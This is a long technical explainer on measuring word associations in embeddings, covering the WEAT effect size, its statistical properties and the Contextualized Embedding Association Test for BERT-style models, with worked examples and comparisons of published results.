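# The combined effect size: measuring word associations in BERT-style models over many sentence contexts

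## The association test for fixed word vectors

Association tests for word embeddings measure whether a language model places one group of words, such as men's names, closer to a given idea, such as careers, than it places another group. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016; final version published in *Science* in 2017). The WEAT needs one fixed list of numbers for each word, but newer models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produce a different list for the same word in every sentence. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, extended the test to such models by running it over thousands of sampled sentences and averaging the WEAT results into one number, the combined effect size.

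### Word vectors and cosine similarity

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word as a point in space. Training algorithms derive the numbers from the words that appear near that word in text. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "wedding" and "marriage" end up close together. Caliskan and colleagues got their main results with GloVe, an algorithm that works from counts of which words occur within ten words of one another. They used vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. The collection has 2.2 million vectors of 300 numbers each.

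The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the cosine. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, fairly call cosine similarity an "imperfect mathematical proxy for semantic similarity". The measures below are built on cosine similarity, so they share this imperfection.

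GloVe vectors are static embeddings, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence. The name "Will" and the verb "Will" at the start of a question therefore share a vector. For this reason, Caliskan and colleagues discarded the least name-like fifth of their candidates in a side analysis of names. BERT produces contextual embeddings. It computes each word's vector from the word and the rest of the sentence, so "Bill" has different vectors in "Bill called his sister" and "the Senate passed the Bill". The WEAT formulas work on either kind of vector, but the static case is simpler because each word has only one.

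### Four sets of words

The WEAT copies the design of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. People taking an IAT sort words into categories under time pressure, and they respond faster when they associate the two categories that share a response. In the original study, 32 participants found it easier to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the reverse. Psychologists still argue about how well the IAT measures a person's hidden biases, but Caliskan and colleagues did not use it for that purpose. They kept its word lists and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity.

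The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The targets are the words under study, and the attributes define the association. The standing example here will be the career/family test, C6 in the numbering of Guo and Caliskan. Its lists come from an online IAT by Brian Nosek, Mahzarin Banaji and Greenwald:

| Set | Words |
|---|---|
| X, male names | John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill |
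| Y, female names | Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna |
| A, career words | executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career |
| B, family words | home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives |

Each target word w first gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

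For "Amy", average the eight cosines between "Amy" and the career words, then subtract the average of the eight cosines between "Amy" and the family words. A positive score puts the name nearer to career, a negative one nearer to family. Sixteen names give sixteen scores, and the effect size (ES) compares the two groups of eight:

ES = (mean score over X − mean score over Y) / standard deviation of the scores over X and Y together

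Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the career/family test on the GloVe vectors. The effect size for the roughly 39,000 people who took the online IAT was 0.72. These figures don't show that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as those people, and the paper warns against such comparisons. The "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so its standard deviation measures how much sixteen names differ from one another, while the standard deviation in an IAT measures variation in human reaction times.

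Other evidence suggests that these similarities reflect something real. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words for their closeness to female and male terms, using a slightly different normalisation, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. They also repeated the association tests with vectors that another algorithm, word2vec, had learned from Google News, and again found large, statistically significant effects.

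### One effect size by hand

Suppose each target group has only two words, and that the cosines have already produced these constructed association scores:

- first group: 0.05 and 0.03
- second group: −0.01 and 0.01

The first group's mean is 0.04 and the second's is 0.00, so the difference in means is 0.04. The standard deviation is calculated over all four scores. Their mean is 0.02, and their deviations from it are 0.03, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.01. The squared deviations sum to 0.0020. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0005, so the standard deviation is 0.0224. The effect size is 0.04/0.0224 = 1.79.

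Dividing by four, the number of scores, gives the population standard deviation. Dividing by three gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0258, and a smaller effect size, 1.55, from the same scores. Published work differs on which version to use. Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, while Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.weat*, part of a software library for such tests, calls a routine that computes the population version by default. The two results differ by about 3% with sixteen names, but with four words the difference is large enough that comparing results across papers requires knowing which version each one used.

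Could a difference like this come from an arbitrary grouping of the words? Caliskan and colleagues answer with a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the two target sets do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B, in which case the labels "first group" and "second group" are arbitrary and one may shuffle them. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The procedure pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds the observed one. (The paper's prose describes a shuffling of the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets, and the formula is what later work follows.)

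Four words allow six splits:

| First group | Second group | Test statistic | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.03 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.08 | 1.79 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.05, −0.01 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.03, 0.01 | 0.05, −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.03, −0.01 | 0.05, 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.89 |
| 0.01, −0.01 | 0.05, 0.03 | −0.08 | −1.79 |

The top row is the real grouping. No other split scores higher, so the formula gives p = 0, but with only six splits, that is weak evidence. Many statisticians would also count the observed split, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17. The career/family test has 12,870 splits, and its p-value was 0.001 or below.

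The test is one-sided, so it counts only splits that show a stronger association in the predicted direction than the real grouping does. If the real grouping had been the bottom row, the p-value would have been 5/6, even though the association would have been just as strong in the opposite direction.

### The ceiling of 2 and Cohen's labels

The result of 1.79 is very large by the standards of psychology, and it is close to the largest value the formula can give. When the two groups are the same size and the formula uses the population standard deviation, the effect size always lies between −2 and 2.

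To see why, write the difference between the group means as 2δ. The overall mean then lies halfway between them, at a distance δ from each. The population variance of all the scores has two parts: the average variance inside the groups, W, and the part due to the gap between them, δ². Therefore

ES = 2δ / √(W + δ²)

W cannot be negative, so the denominator is at least |δ| and the ratio never exceeds 2 in absolute value. It reaches 2 only when W is zero, which means all the words within each group have the same score. In the worked example, δ is 0.02 and W is 0.0001, which gives 0.04/√0.0005 = 1.79, as before.

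Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, give a different proof of the same bound, and theirs also covers groups of unequal size. With m words in one group and n in total, the bound is n/√(m(n − m)), so the effect size for one word against three could reach 2.31. Using the sample standard deviation lowers the bound, to 1.73 for two words against two and 1.94 for eight against eight.

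Caliskan and colleagues present their effect sizes alongside those of the IAT, using the same symbol d, and cite the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventional labels: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Guo and Caliskan also use the labels for medium and large. But the usual Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation *within* the groups, and it has no upper limit. In the worked example, the standard deviation within each group is 0.01, so the usual d would be 0.04/0.01 = 4. For groups of equal size, the usual d converts to the WEAT effect size by ES = d/√(1 + d²/4). The two scales nearly agree for small values, where a d of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and a d of 0.8 becomes 0.74, but they diverge for larger ones. A d of 2 becomes 1.41, a d of 4 becomes 1.79, and a d of 10 becomes 1.96. An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 on the WEAT scale is therefore a far bigger change in separation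 than an increase from 0.3 to 0.5.

The labels also do little to distinguish the results, since all ten tests in the *Science* paper have effect sizes between 1.06 and 1.81 and so count as "large". When the word lists are short, a large effect size can also arise by chance. Four of the six splits in the table above have an effect size above 0.8 or below −0.8, though five of the six groupings are arbitrary. This problem is best discussed with the standard error and p-value of the pooled result.

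More important for interpretation, the effect size measures how cleanly the groups separate relative to their spread, so the absolute distance between them cancels out. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give an example in which "he" and "man" score 0.5 and 0.3, while "woman" and "she" score −0.6 and −0.3. The group means are 0.85 apart, about twenty times the gap in the worked example, and the effect size is about 1.92 (they print 1.93). If the scores were instead 0.021 and 0.019 against 0.001 and −0.001, the gap would be only 0.02, half that of the worked example, but the effect size would rise to 1.99 because the scores within each group would be almost equal.

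Schröder and colleagues showed that this happens with real models too. They computed the scores of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The effect size was lower for a selection of titles in which the two groups were clearly separated than for one in which they were not quite separable. They conclude that the WEAT can confirm that an association exists but is a poor measure of its strength, although they allow that a large difference between two effect sizes is probably still meaningful.

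The effect size can be 0 even when every target word is more strongly associated with one attribute set than the other. This happens, for example, if each target group consists of two words with scores of 0.05 and −0.05, because the group means are then equal. If all the target words have the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

### The choice of attribute words

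In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) object that a tester can get the result they want by choosing the attribute words. When they compared "door" with "curtain" using "masculine" and "feminine" as the attributes, "door" was more male, with an effect size of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.0. But when they used "woman" and "man", "door" was more female, with the same effect size and p-value. The result for "dog" and "cat" reversed in the same way.

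These demonstrations use one word per set, which explains much of their result. With a single word in each target group there is no spread inside the groups, so W is zero and the effect size has to be 2 or −2 (unless the two scores tie). The p-value also has only two possible values, because two words allow two splits. It is 0 if the difference goes the predicted way and 0.5 if it does not. One of the dog/cat comparisons reached the maximum effect size with a test statistic of 0.001. Comparing eight names with eight does not automatically produce the maximum, and Caliskan and colleagues limited their own choice of words by using lists that psychologists had drawn up for other purposes. The door and curtain examples show that the sign of an association can depend on which words stand for "male" and "female", but they do not discredit the career/family result. Longer lists make this dependence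 harder to exploit but do not rule it out.

In the same paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that the test's result can depend on how often the attribute words occur. In GloVe and similar static embeddings, a vector's length grows with the frequency of its word, and cosine similarity divides by that length. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a word equally associated with two attribute words has the same cosine similarity to both only if the two occur equally often in the training text. "Man" and "woman" roughly meet this condition, but the career and family words were not chosen to meet it. The resulting distortion varies with how strongly each name relates to the attribute words, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's may not cancel it completely. The proof covers only static embeddings of this type, and extending it to BERT would require further argument.

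The score is also ambiguous in a simpler way, even when the word lists are well chosen. The WEAT compares the two groups only with each other, so an effect size of 1.79 on the career/family test does not by itself establish that male names go with career and female names with family. If the first group in the constructed scores is male names and the second is female names, the male names average 0.04, a lean towards career, and the female names average 0.00, no lean at all. Adding 0.06 to all four scores makes both groups lean towards career, but the effect size is still 1.79. Likewise, the published effect size of 1.21 for young people's names against old people's names on pleasantness does not by itself establish that old people's names are closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones.

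The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) deals with this by splitting the score into its component associations. It reports the ordinary effect size, then a separate effect size for each target group against the two attribute sets, and finally the cosine similarities between each target group and each attribute set. For the constructed example the last level might read as follows:

| | Career words | Family words | Difference |
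|---|---|---|---|
| Male names | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Female names | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Four averages are enough to show that the male names produce the whole effect and that the underlying cosines differ by a few hundredths. Researchers could still choose convenient attribute words, but readers who see the averages would immediately notice a maximal effect size that rests on a difference of 0.001, like the one for "dog" and "cat".

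## Why one vector per word understates variability

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so gender associations can appear in one sentence and not in another. In Guo and Caliskan's example, BERT completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but it completed both "The man is known for his" and "The woman is known for her" with "wit". Whether a tester finds a stereotype can therefore depend on which sentences they try.

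Anyone who runs the WEAT on BERT therefore has to decide how to handle a word's many vectors. Most early studies reduced each word to a single vector and ran the test once. Guo and Caliskan's method, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), instead pools the effect sizes from many runs. The two procedures can give quite different results from the same vectors.

### Ways to get a single vector

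One option is to test a static embedding instead of the contextual vectors. GloVe would serve as a rough guide to what models absorb from web text, but it is a different model with different training data. A static embedding derived from the contextual model is a closer substitute. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings* (2021) distils such an embedding. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a faster method, Model2Vec, which passes a whole vocabulary through a text-embedding model and compresses the output into a lookup table. The main advantage of these tables is speed, but they hold only one entry per word, so a WEAT on them can't detect any effect of sentence context.

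Another option is to average a word's vectors over many sentences. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared this with feeding the word into the model on its own, an unnatural input that probably never appeared in training. They checked how well the cosine similarities of the resulting vectors matched human ratings of word pairs. Averaging matched the ratings much better, and the match improved with more sentences. On one list of pairs, the rank correlation for a 12-layer BERT was 0.52 with 10,000 sentences in total, 0.70 with 100,000 and 0.73 with 500,000, against 0.69 for GloVe. Their vocabulary had 2,005 words, so 10,000 sentences is only about five per word, and an average over so few is still a noisy representation of a word.

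The third option is to put each word into a bare template sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which uses templates such as "This is Katie." for the target words and "There is love." for the attribute words. The templates carry as little meaning as possible, so that the result reflects the inserted word rather than the words that usually surround it in the training text. SEAT then runs the WEAT on one vector per sentence, which for BERT is the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word itself, arguing that a whole-sentence vector can obscure the word's associations.

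Tan and Celis ran the career/family test with both kinds of vector, and also with each word fed in alone. ELMo, in the table below, is a contextual model slightly older than BERT, and GPT and GPT-2 are early models from OpenAI:

| Model | Word alone | Whole template sentence | Word inside the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| BERT-base | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| BERT-large | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
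| GPT | −0.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | −0.27 | 0.25 | −0.26 |

With the same names and attribute words, the effect size for BERT-base ranges from −0.74 to 0.67 depending on which vector represents the sentence. All six models have a negative effect size when the words are fed in alone, which would mean that female names are closer to career words than male names are. Tan and Celis note that none of their negative results was statistically significant, but their test was one-sided, so it could not have found a negative effect significant.

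The two template versions disagree on other tests too. Across all their tests and models, Tan and Celis found 93 cases with a significant association in at least one version. Only 35 were significant in both, while 34 were significant only with the word's vector and 24 only with the sentence's vector. Tan and Celis recommend using both, which is sensible for catching as many associations as possible but leaves open which effect size to report.

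SEAT's developers expected the maths/arts and science/arts tests to give similar p-values, since both contrast a technical subject with the arts. With template sentences, GloVe's p-values were similar, but BERT's and GPT's were not. The developers suggest that the templates may be less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such models, and they warn that the results may not hold for other words or sentences. Newer text-embedding models are also sensitive to such details. *One Word Is Not Enough* reports that they do well on word similarity when the word comes with a suitable prompt.

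Guo and Caliskan regard the Tan and Celis scores as individual samples from a much wider distribution of effect sizes. This is reasonable, although sentences such as "This is Katie." were not chosen at random.

### How much a single vector leaves out

The most quoted study of how much a word's vector varies with context is Ethayarajh's (2019) *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which examined ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. These models compute vectors in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the one before. Ethayarajh took sentences from public benchmarks on sentence similarity, kept the words that occurred in at least five different contexts, and recorded each word's vector in every context at every layer. "Dog", for instance, occurs in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back".

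For each word, Ethayarajh stacked the vectors as the rows of a matrix and calculated

maximum explainable variance = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. If "dog" had the same vector in every sentence, one direction would account for all the data and the result would be 1. A result near 0 means no single direction accounts for much of it. The measure is an upper limit on how much one vector per word can account for, because it uses the best possible direction for each word. A GloVe vector would normally account for less.

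The raw figure needs a correction for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of almost 1, so one direction explains much of the variance in any collection of word vectors. Ethayarajh therefore calculated the same share for randomly chosen words and subtracted it. After this adjustment, a static embedding explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer of all three models.

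Ethayarajh concludes that a word's vector varies more because of the range of contexts the word appears in than because of the number of its meanings. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable, even though they don't have many senses. If BERT stored one vector for the rodent "mouse" and another for the computer "mouse", the alternative described in a Stanford AI Lab post on the paper, a few directions would explain most of the variation. Psychologists chose the words in the WEAT lists to be unambiguous, but even a word with one meaning, such as "salary", has a vector that changes from sentence to sentence.

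It would be easy to read the 5% figure as saying that a word's vectors have almost nothing in common, and that is probably wrong. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, analysed about 12 million BERT vectors from a sample of book text. They split the average squared length of a word's vectors, Q, into two parts:

Q = M + V

M is the squared length of the word's average vector, and V is the variance around that average. In the sixth layer of BERT, M is 239.9 and V is 254.2 for "once", so the average vector accounts for 49% of the total of 494.1. For "winked", M is 404.5 and V is 81.1, so the average vector accounts for 83% of the total of 485.6.

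These numbers are hard to reconcile with Ethayarajh's. The strongest direction must account for at least as much as the direction of the average vector, so his formula should give at least 49% for "once". But he reports that even the unadjusted average is below 5% in every layer of BERT. The two papers used slightly different versions of BERT and different sentences, but those differences can't explain so large a gap. One possible explanation is that his calculation first subtracted each word's average vector, as standard software for principal components does. In that case, his figure would describe only the variation around the average, and would show that this variation is spread over many directions.

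On the more cautious reading, a single vector for each of these two words loses between a sixth and a half of the total. That is still enough to affect an association test, because the scores in the worked example differ by a few hundredths and a modest change in a name's vector can reverse the order of two names. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also found that context, as opposed to differences between words, accounts for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, and Guo and Caliskan take their BERT vectors from the deepest one.

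### A million effect sizes from twenty words

Once each word has several vectors, the number of possible effect sizes grows very quickly. In Guo and Caliskan's example, a test has four sets of five words, and each word occurs in two contexts. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to select one vector per word, and each selection gives an effect size. The career/family test has 32 words, so two contexts each would give about 4.3 billion selections. With 100 contexts per word there would be 10^64, which is too many to compute, so CEAT samples them.

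The million effect sizes all come from the same 40 vectors, so they are not a million independent pieces of evidence. Two selections that differ in one word use the same vectors for the other 19. The million is the number of results the WEAT could have produced, and a study that uses one vector per word reports only one of them.

A draw is a selection of one vector for every word. The table below adds two draws to the constructed example, using the same four target words in different sentences. The standard deviation is again the population version.

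| Draw | First group | Second group | Difference in means | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.03 | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0224 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0187 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.0122 | −0.82 |

Draw 3 reverses the association. If the attribute vectors were the same in all three draws, one could also mix scores across draws, taking the first word's score from draw 1, the second's from draw 3, and so on. The 81 possible combinations have effect sizes from −1.15 to 1.98, which is most of the range the formula allows.

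Now suppose that a researcher averages each word's three scores before calculating anything else. The first group's scores become 0.023 and 0.033, and the second group's become 0.013 and 0.010. The difference in means is 0.0167, the standard deviation is 0.0091, and the effect size is 1.83. The plain mean of the three separate effect sizes is only 0.68. (CEAT uses a weighted mean, which changes the figure somewhat.)

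The single figure of 1.83 does not show that one draw in three had an effect in the opposite direction. It is also larger than the effect size of any single draw, because averaging each word's scores shrinks the standard deviation but leaves the difference in means at 0.0167, the average of the three draws' differences. The first word, for example, scores 0.05, 0.02 and 0.00 in its three sentences. Averaging cancels most of this variation, so the words' averaged scores are much closer together than their scores in a typical draw. The standard deviations of the separate draws average 0.0178, about twice the 0.0091 for the averaged scores. Dividing by 0.0178 would reduce the effect size to 0.94. The rest of the drop, to 0.68, occurs because the draws with larger differences also happen to have larger standard deviations.

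### Why context noise shrinks every draw

This is a general feature of the effect size and doesn't depend on the three invented draws. The derivation below uses the formula and constructed numbers, not measurements of any model.

Give every target word a typical score, meaning its average over all sentences. Let D be the difference between the two groups' typical scores, and let σ_w be the standard deviation of the typical scores over all the target words. With D = 0.04 and σ_w = 0.025, a test on the typical scores gives

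ES = D / σ_w = 0.04 / 0.025 = 1.6

In a single draw, each word's score is its typical score plus a deviation that depends on the sentence. Call the standard deviation of this context noise σ_c. The noise raises some names and lowers others, so on average it leaves D unchanged. It does widen the spread of the scores. If the noise is independent from word to word, variances add, and with σ_c = 0.03 a typical draw has

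ES ≈ D / √(σ_w² + σ_c²) = 0.04 / √(0.000625 + 0.0009) = 0.04 / 0.039 = 1.02

The association between names and careers is exactly as strong as before, but the effect size has lost more than a third of its value. Averaging several sentences per word before running the test recovers part of the loss, because averaging n sentences divides the noise variance by n:

| Sentences averaged per word | Remaining noise (standard deviation) | Effect size |
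|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.60 |

Pooling many draws doesn't have this effect. Each draw uses one sentence per word, so its effect size falls around 1.02, and the mean of 10,000 draws is also about 1.02. More draws make this estimate more precise but don't move it toward 1.6.

Both numbers are valid, but 1.6 measures how well the two groups of names separate when each name is represented by its typical score, while 1.02 measures how well they separate when each name appears in one random sentence, which is closer to how a language model processes names in use. Comparing the two is misleading, for instance when a CEAT result for BERT is set beside a WEAT result for GloVe, whose vectors already combine all the contexts in the training text. Context noise also affects comparisons between contextual models.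 A model with the same D and σ_w but twice the context noise would have an effect size of 0.62, so a ranking of models by combined effect size partly reflects how much their vectors vary with context.

For simplicity, the derivation treats the noise in each name's score as independent, but a new sentence for "wedding" shifts the scores of all the names at once. The part of the shift that all the names share cancels out of the effect size, so only the rest counts as noise. The derivation also ignores the effect of short word lists. With eight names in each group, the noise also moves the difference in means, by a standard deviation of 0.03 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.015, so individual draws scatter around 1.02.

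Researchers who average usually average the vectors, not the scores. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than they are, and cosine similarity divides by that shorter length. If all of a word's vectors have the same length, the cosine between their average and a fixed attribute vector equals √(Q/M) times the average of the separate cosines. This factor is √(494.1/239.9) = 1.44 for "once" and 1.10 for "winked". Averaging the vectors therefore enlarges scores more for words that vary more with context. A factor shared by all sixteen names would cancel out of the effect size, but Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that frequent words tend to vary more, so a common name would usually get a larger boost than a rare one.

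### The "type error" argument

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) call it a "type error" to give contextual embeddings a single bias value. The phrase is a programmer's term for using one kind of object where another belongs. A static embedding's bias can be a number because its vectors are fixed, but a contextual model produces vectors only when given text, so its bias has to be a function of that text. In their example, BERT's gender associations will differ between *New York Times* articles and posts from a misogynistic forum.

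They propose two measures that take a body of text. The first uses the method of Bommasani and colleagues to average a word's vectors over every occurrence in the text. They acknowledge that averaging may distort the associations in the original vectors, so they also propose probing. In probing, people read sentences that mention, say, a nurse, and label each one as associating the nurse with women, with men or with neither. A linear classifier learns to predict these labels from BERT's vectors for the word. The researchers then run the classifier on new sentences and count how often it predicts each group.

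On English Wikipedia, with the final layer of BERT-base, averaging and probing mostly give scores with the same sign but different sizes. Positive scores lean female and negative scores lean male. "Nurse" scores 0.066 with averaging and 0.111 with probing, "carpenter" scores −0.020 and −0.384, and "librarian" scores −0.003 and −0.333. Averaging would suggest that BERT treats librarians as neutral, while probing would suggest that it treats them as strongly male. But the probing classifier learns to reproduce labels that people gave to the text, so its score for "librarian" may largely reflect Wikipedia's coverage of men who ran famous libraries. The score shows that BERT's vectors carry this information, but not that BERT associates librarians with men regardless of the sentence.

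Both measures also produce one number per body of text, just as CEAT does. The type error argument is therefore best read as requiring researchers to name the text. They can do this for a combined effect size by reporting it as a value for BERT on 2014 Reddit comments, the source of Guo and Caliskan's sentences. Bommasani and Liang inaccurately list CEAT among the methods that average representations across contexts. CEAT averages effect sizes, which can give a very different result (0.68 against 1.83 in the three draws above). Their objection doesn't depend on this description, though, because a combined effect size reported without its text would be a type error however it was calculated.

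CEAT has an advantage over both alternatives because it keeps the whole distribution of effect sizes. A reader can see whether an overall value of 0.68 comes from draws that all lie near 0.68 or from draws that run from −0.82 to 1.79. Averaging each word's vectors into one before the test discards this information.

However, the distribution is less informative about contexts than it first appears, because CEAT picks a sentence for each word independently. One draw might combine "John" from a thread about football, "Amy" from a complaint about a landlord and "wedding" from a joke. If such a draw has an effect size of −0.82, the reversed association comes from a mix of 32 unrelated sentences (in the full career/family test), not from any one situation. The spread shows how much the result depends on the choice of sentences, but not which kinds of sentence strengthen or reverse the association.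 To find out whether BERT's associations differ between newspaper articles and forum posts, one would have to collect a separate pool of sentences from each and run the test on each pool.

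## Collecting sentences and extracting the word vectors

Before calculating any statistic, the tester collects sentences containing each test word, runs them through the model and saves the model's vector for the word in each sentence. Changing the source of the sentences, the layer that supplies the vector or the way of handling words that the model splits into pieces can reverse the sign of the result.

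CEAT requires a model's internal vectors, so in practice it is limited to models whose weights anyone can download. Guo and Caliskan had academic access to GPT-3, but they left it out because the interface did not provide vectors. Most companies with closed models still provide only text. Some also sell text embeddings, but these usually come from a separate model, so testing them would not test the chatbot.

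### The source of the sentences

Guo and Caliskan took their sentences from 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. They wanted a sample of the contexts in which people naturally use each word, and they chose Reddit because Rob Voigt and colleagues had found social biases in its comments. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) re-ran CEAT and three other bias tests on five models. They report that Guo and Caliskan kept only four words on either side of the test word, so BERT received about nine words rather than a whole comment.

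The choice of text matters because a word's vector depends partly on the sentence around it. Suppose BERT gives any name an association score of 0.05 in a sentence about work and 0.01 in a sentence about home. On a forum where three quarters of the sentences with male names are about work, but only one quarter of those with female names are, the male names average 0.04 and the female names 0.02. The test result would show a stronger association between male names and career, even though male and female names get the same score in identical sentences.

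As Bommasani and Liang argue, a score describes a model on a particular text. Guo and Caliskan rely on this point to explain their negative results, suggesting that some test words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. They also acknowledge that Reddit reflects the biases of its contributors, who are mostly young, male and American according to Husse and Spitz. Reddit comments also differ from BERT's training text, which came from books and Wikipedia.

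Job applications are a better source of sentences than Reddit for predicting how a model will treat job applications. Describing the model in general takes more than one corpus, and Husse and Spitz suggest also trying news reports and parliamentary debates. Researchers can check where the effect comes from by putting each of the sixteen names into the same natural sentences. If the effect size falls sharply, most of it came from differences in what people write about men and women, but if it hardly changes, the model itself is more likely the source.

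### Natural sentences or templates

Template sentences such as "This is Katie." avoid the problem because every name appears in the same context. They are also easy to reproduce, but they cover very few contexts, and those contexts don't often appear in a model's actual inputs.

Husse and Spitz ran CEAT with both kinds of sentence on ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and the smallest versions of two newer open models, Meta's OPT and the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM. For the natural sentences, they sampled 10,000 Reddit comments from 2014 for each word. The last two columns below average the absolute effect sizes over all eight of their tests, which cover gender, race, disability and other topics:

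| Model | Career/family, templates | Career/family, Reddit | Eight-test average, templates | Eight-test average, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| OPT | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BLOOM | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

In every model except ELMo, the average effect is smaller on Reddit comments than on templates, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3. Context noise would produce this pattern, since templates barely vary and Reddit comments vary a lot. The smaller effects are therefore only weak evidence that the models' associations are weaker on Reddit. It is not clear why ELMo's average effect is larger on Reddit.

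However, noise can't explain a result that clearly changes sign. When Husse and Spitz compared European American and African American names on pleasantness, OPT had an effect size of −0.21 with templates and 0.21 with Reddit comments. GPT-2's effect size went from −0.53 to 0.48 on a test that Guo and Caliskan call I1, which compares the names of African American women and European American men on stereotypes about each group. Husse and Spitz don't recommend one kind of sentence over the other. A tester who is able to use both should do so, and treat a reversal as a sign that the association depends on the text.

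Husse and Spitz also found that some published differences came from a programming error. The SEAT code gave ELMo each sentence as a single string instead of a list of words, so ELMo treated every letter as a word. Tan and Celis built on the same code, so their ELMo results contain the same error. After the correction, ELMo's effect size on the career/family test rose from −0.38 to 1.38 for whole template sentences and from −0.10 to 1.41 for words inside templates. The negative ELMo values in Tan and Celis's template results are therefore unreliable.

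A test with a known answer, such as whether flowers are associated with pleasantness more than insects are, could have exposed the error. Tan and Celis got an effect size of 0.01 for ELMo on that test, while Husse and Spitz got 1.24 with the corrected code. Running such a test first is an easy way to check new extraction code.

### Words that the model splits into pieces

BERT and most later models have a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A common name such as "John" is a single entry, but a rarer one such as "Latoya" may be split into two or three pieces, each with its own vector. The tester then has to use the first piece's vector, the last piece's vector, or the average of all the pieces' vectors.

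Guo and Caliskan used the vector of the last piece. GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so only that vector can reflect the whole word. This argument is weaker for BERT, which processes text in both directions, but they used the last piece there too for consistency.

Husse and Spitz compared all three options and concluded that the choice does not seem to affect the biases they detected. Their own numbers support this for the career/family test but not for others:

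| Model and test | First piece | Last piece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, career/family | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| BERT, I1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, career/family | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2, I1 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
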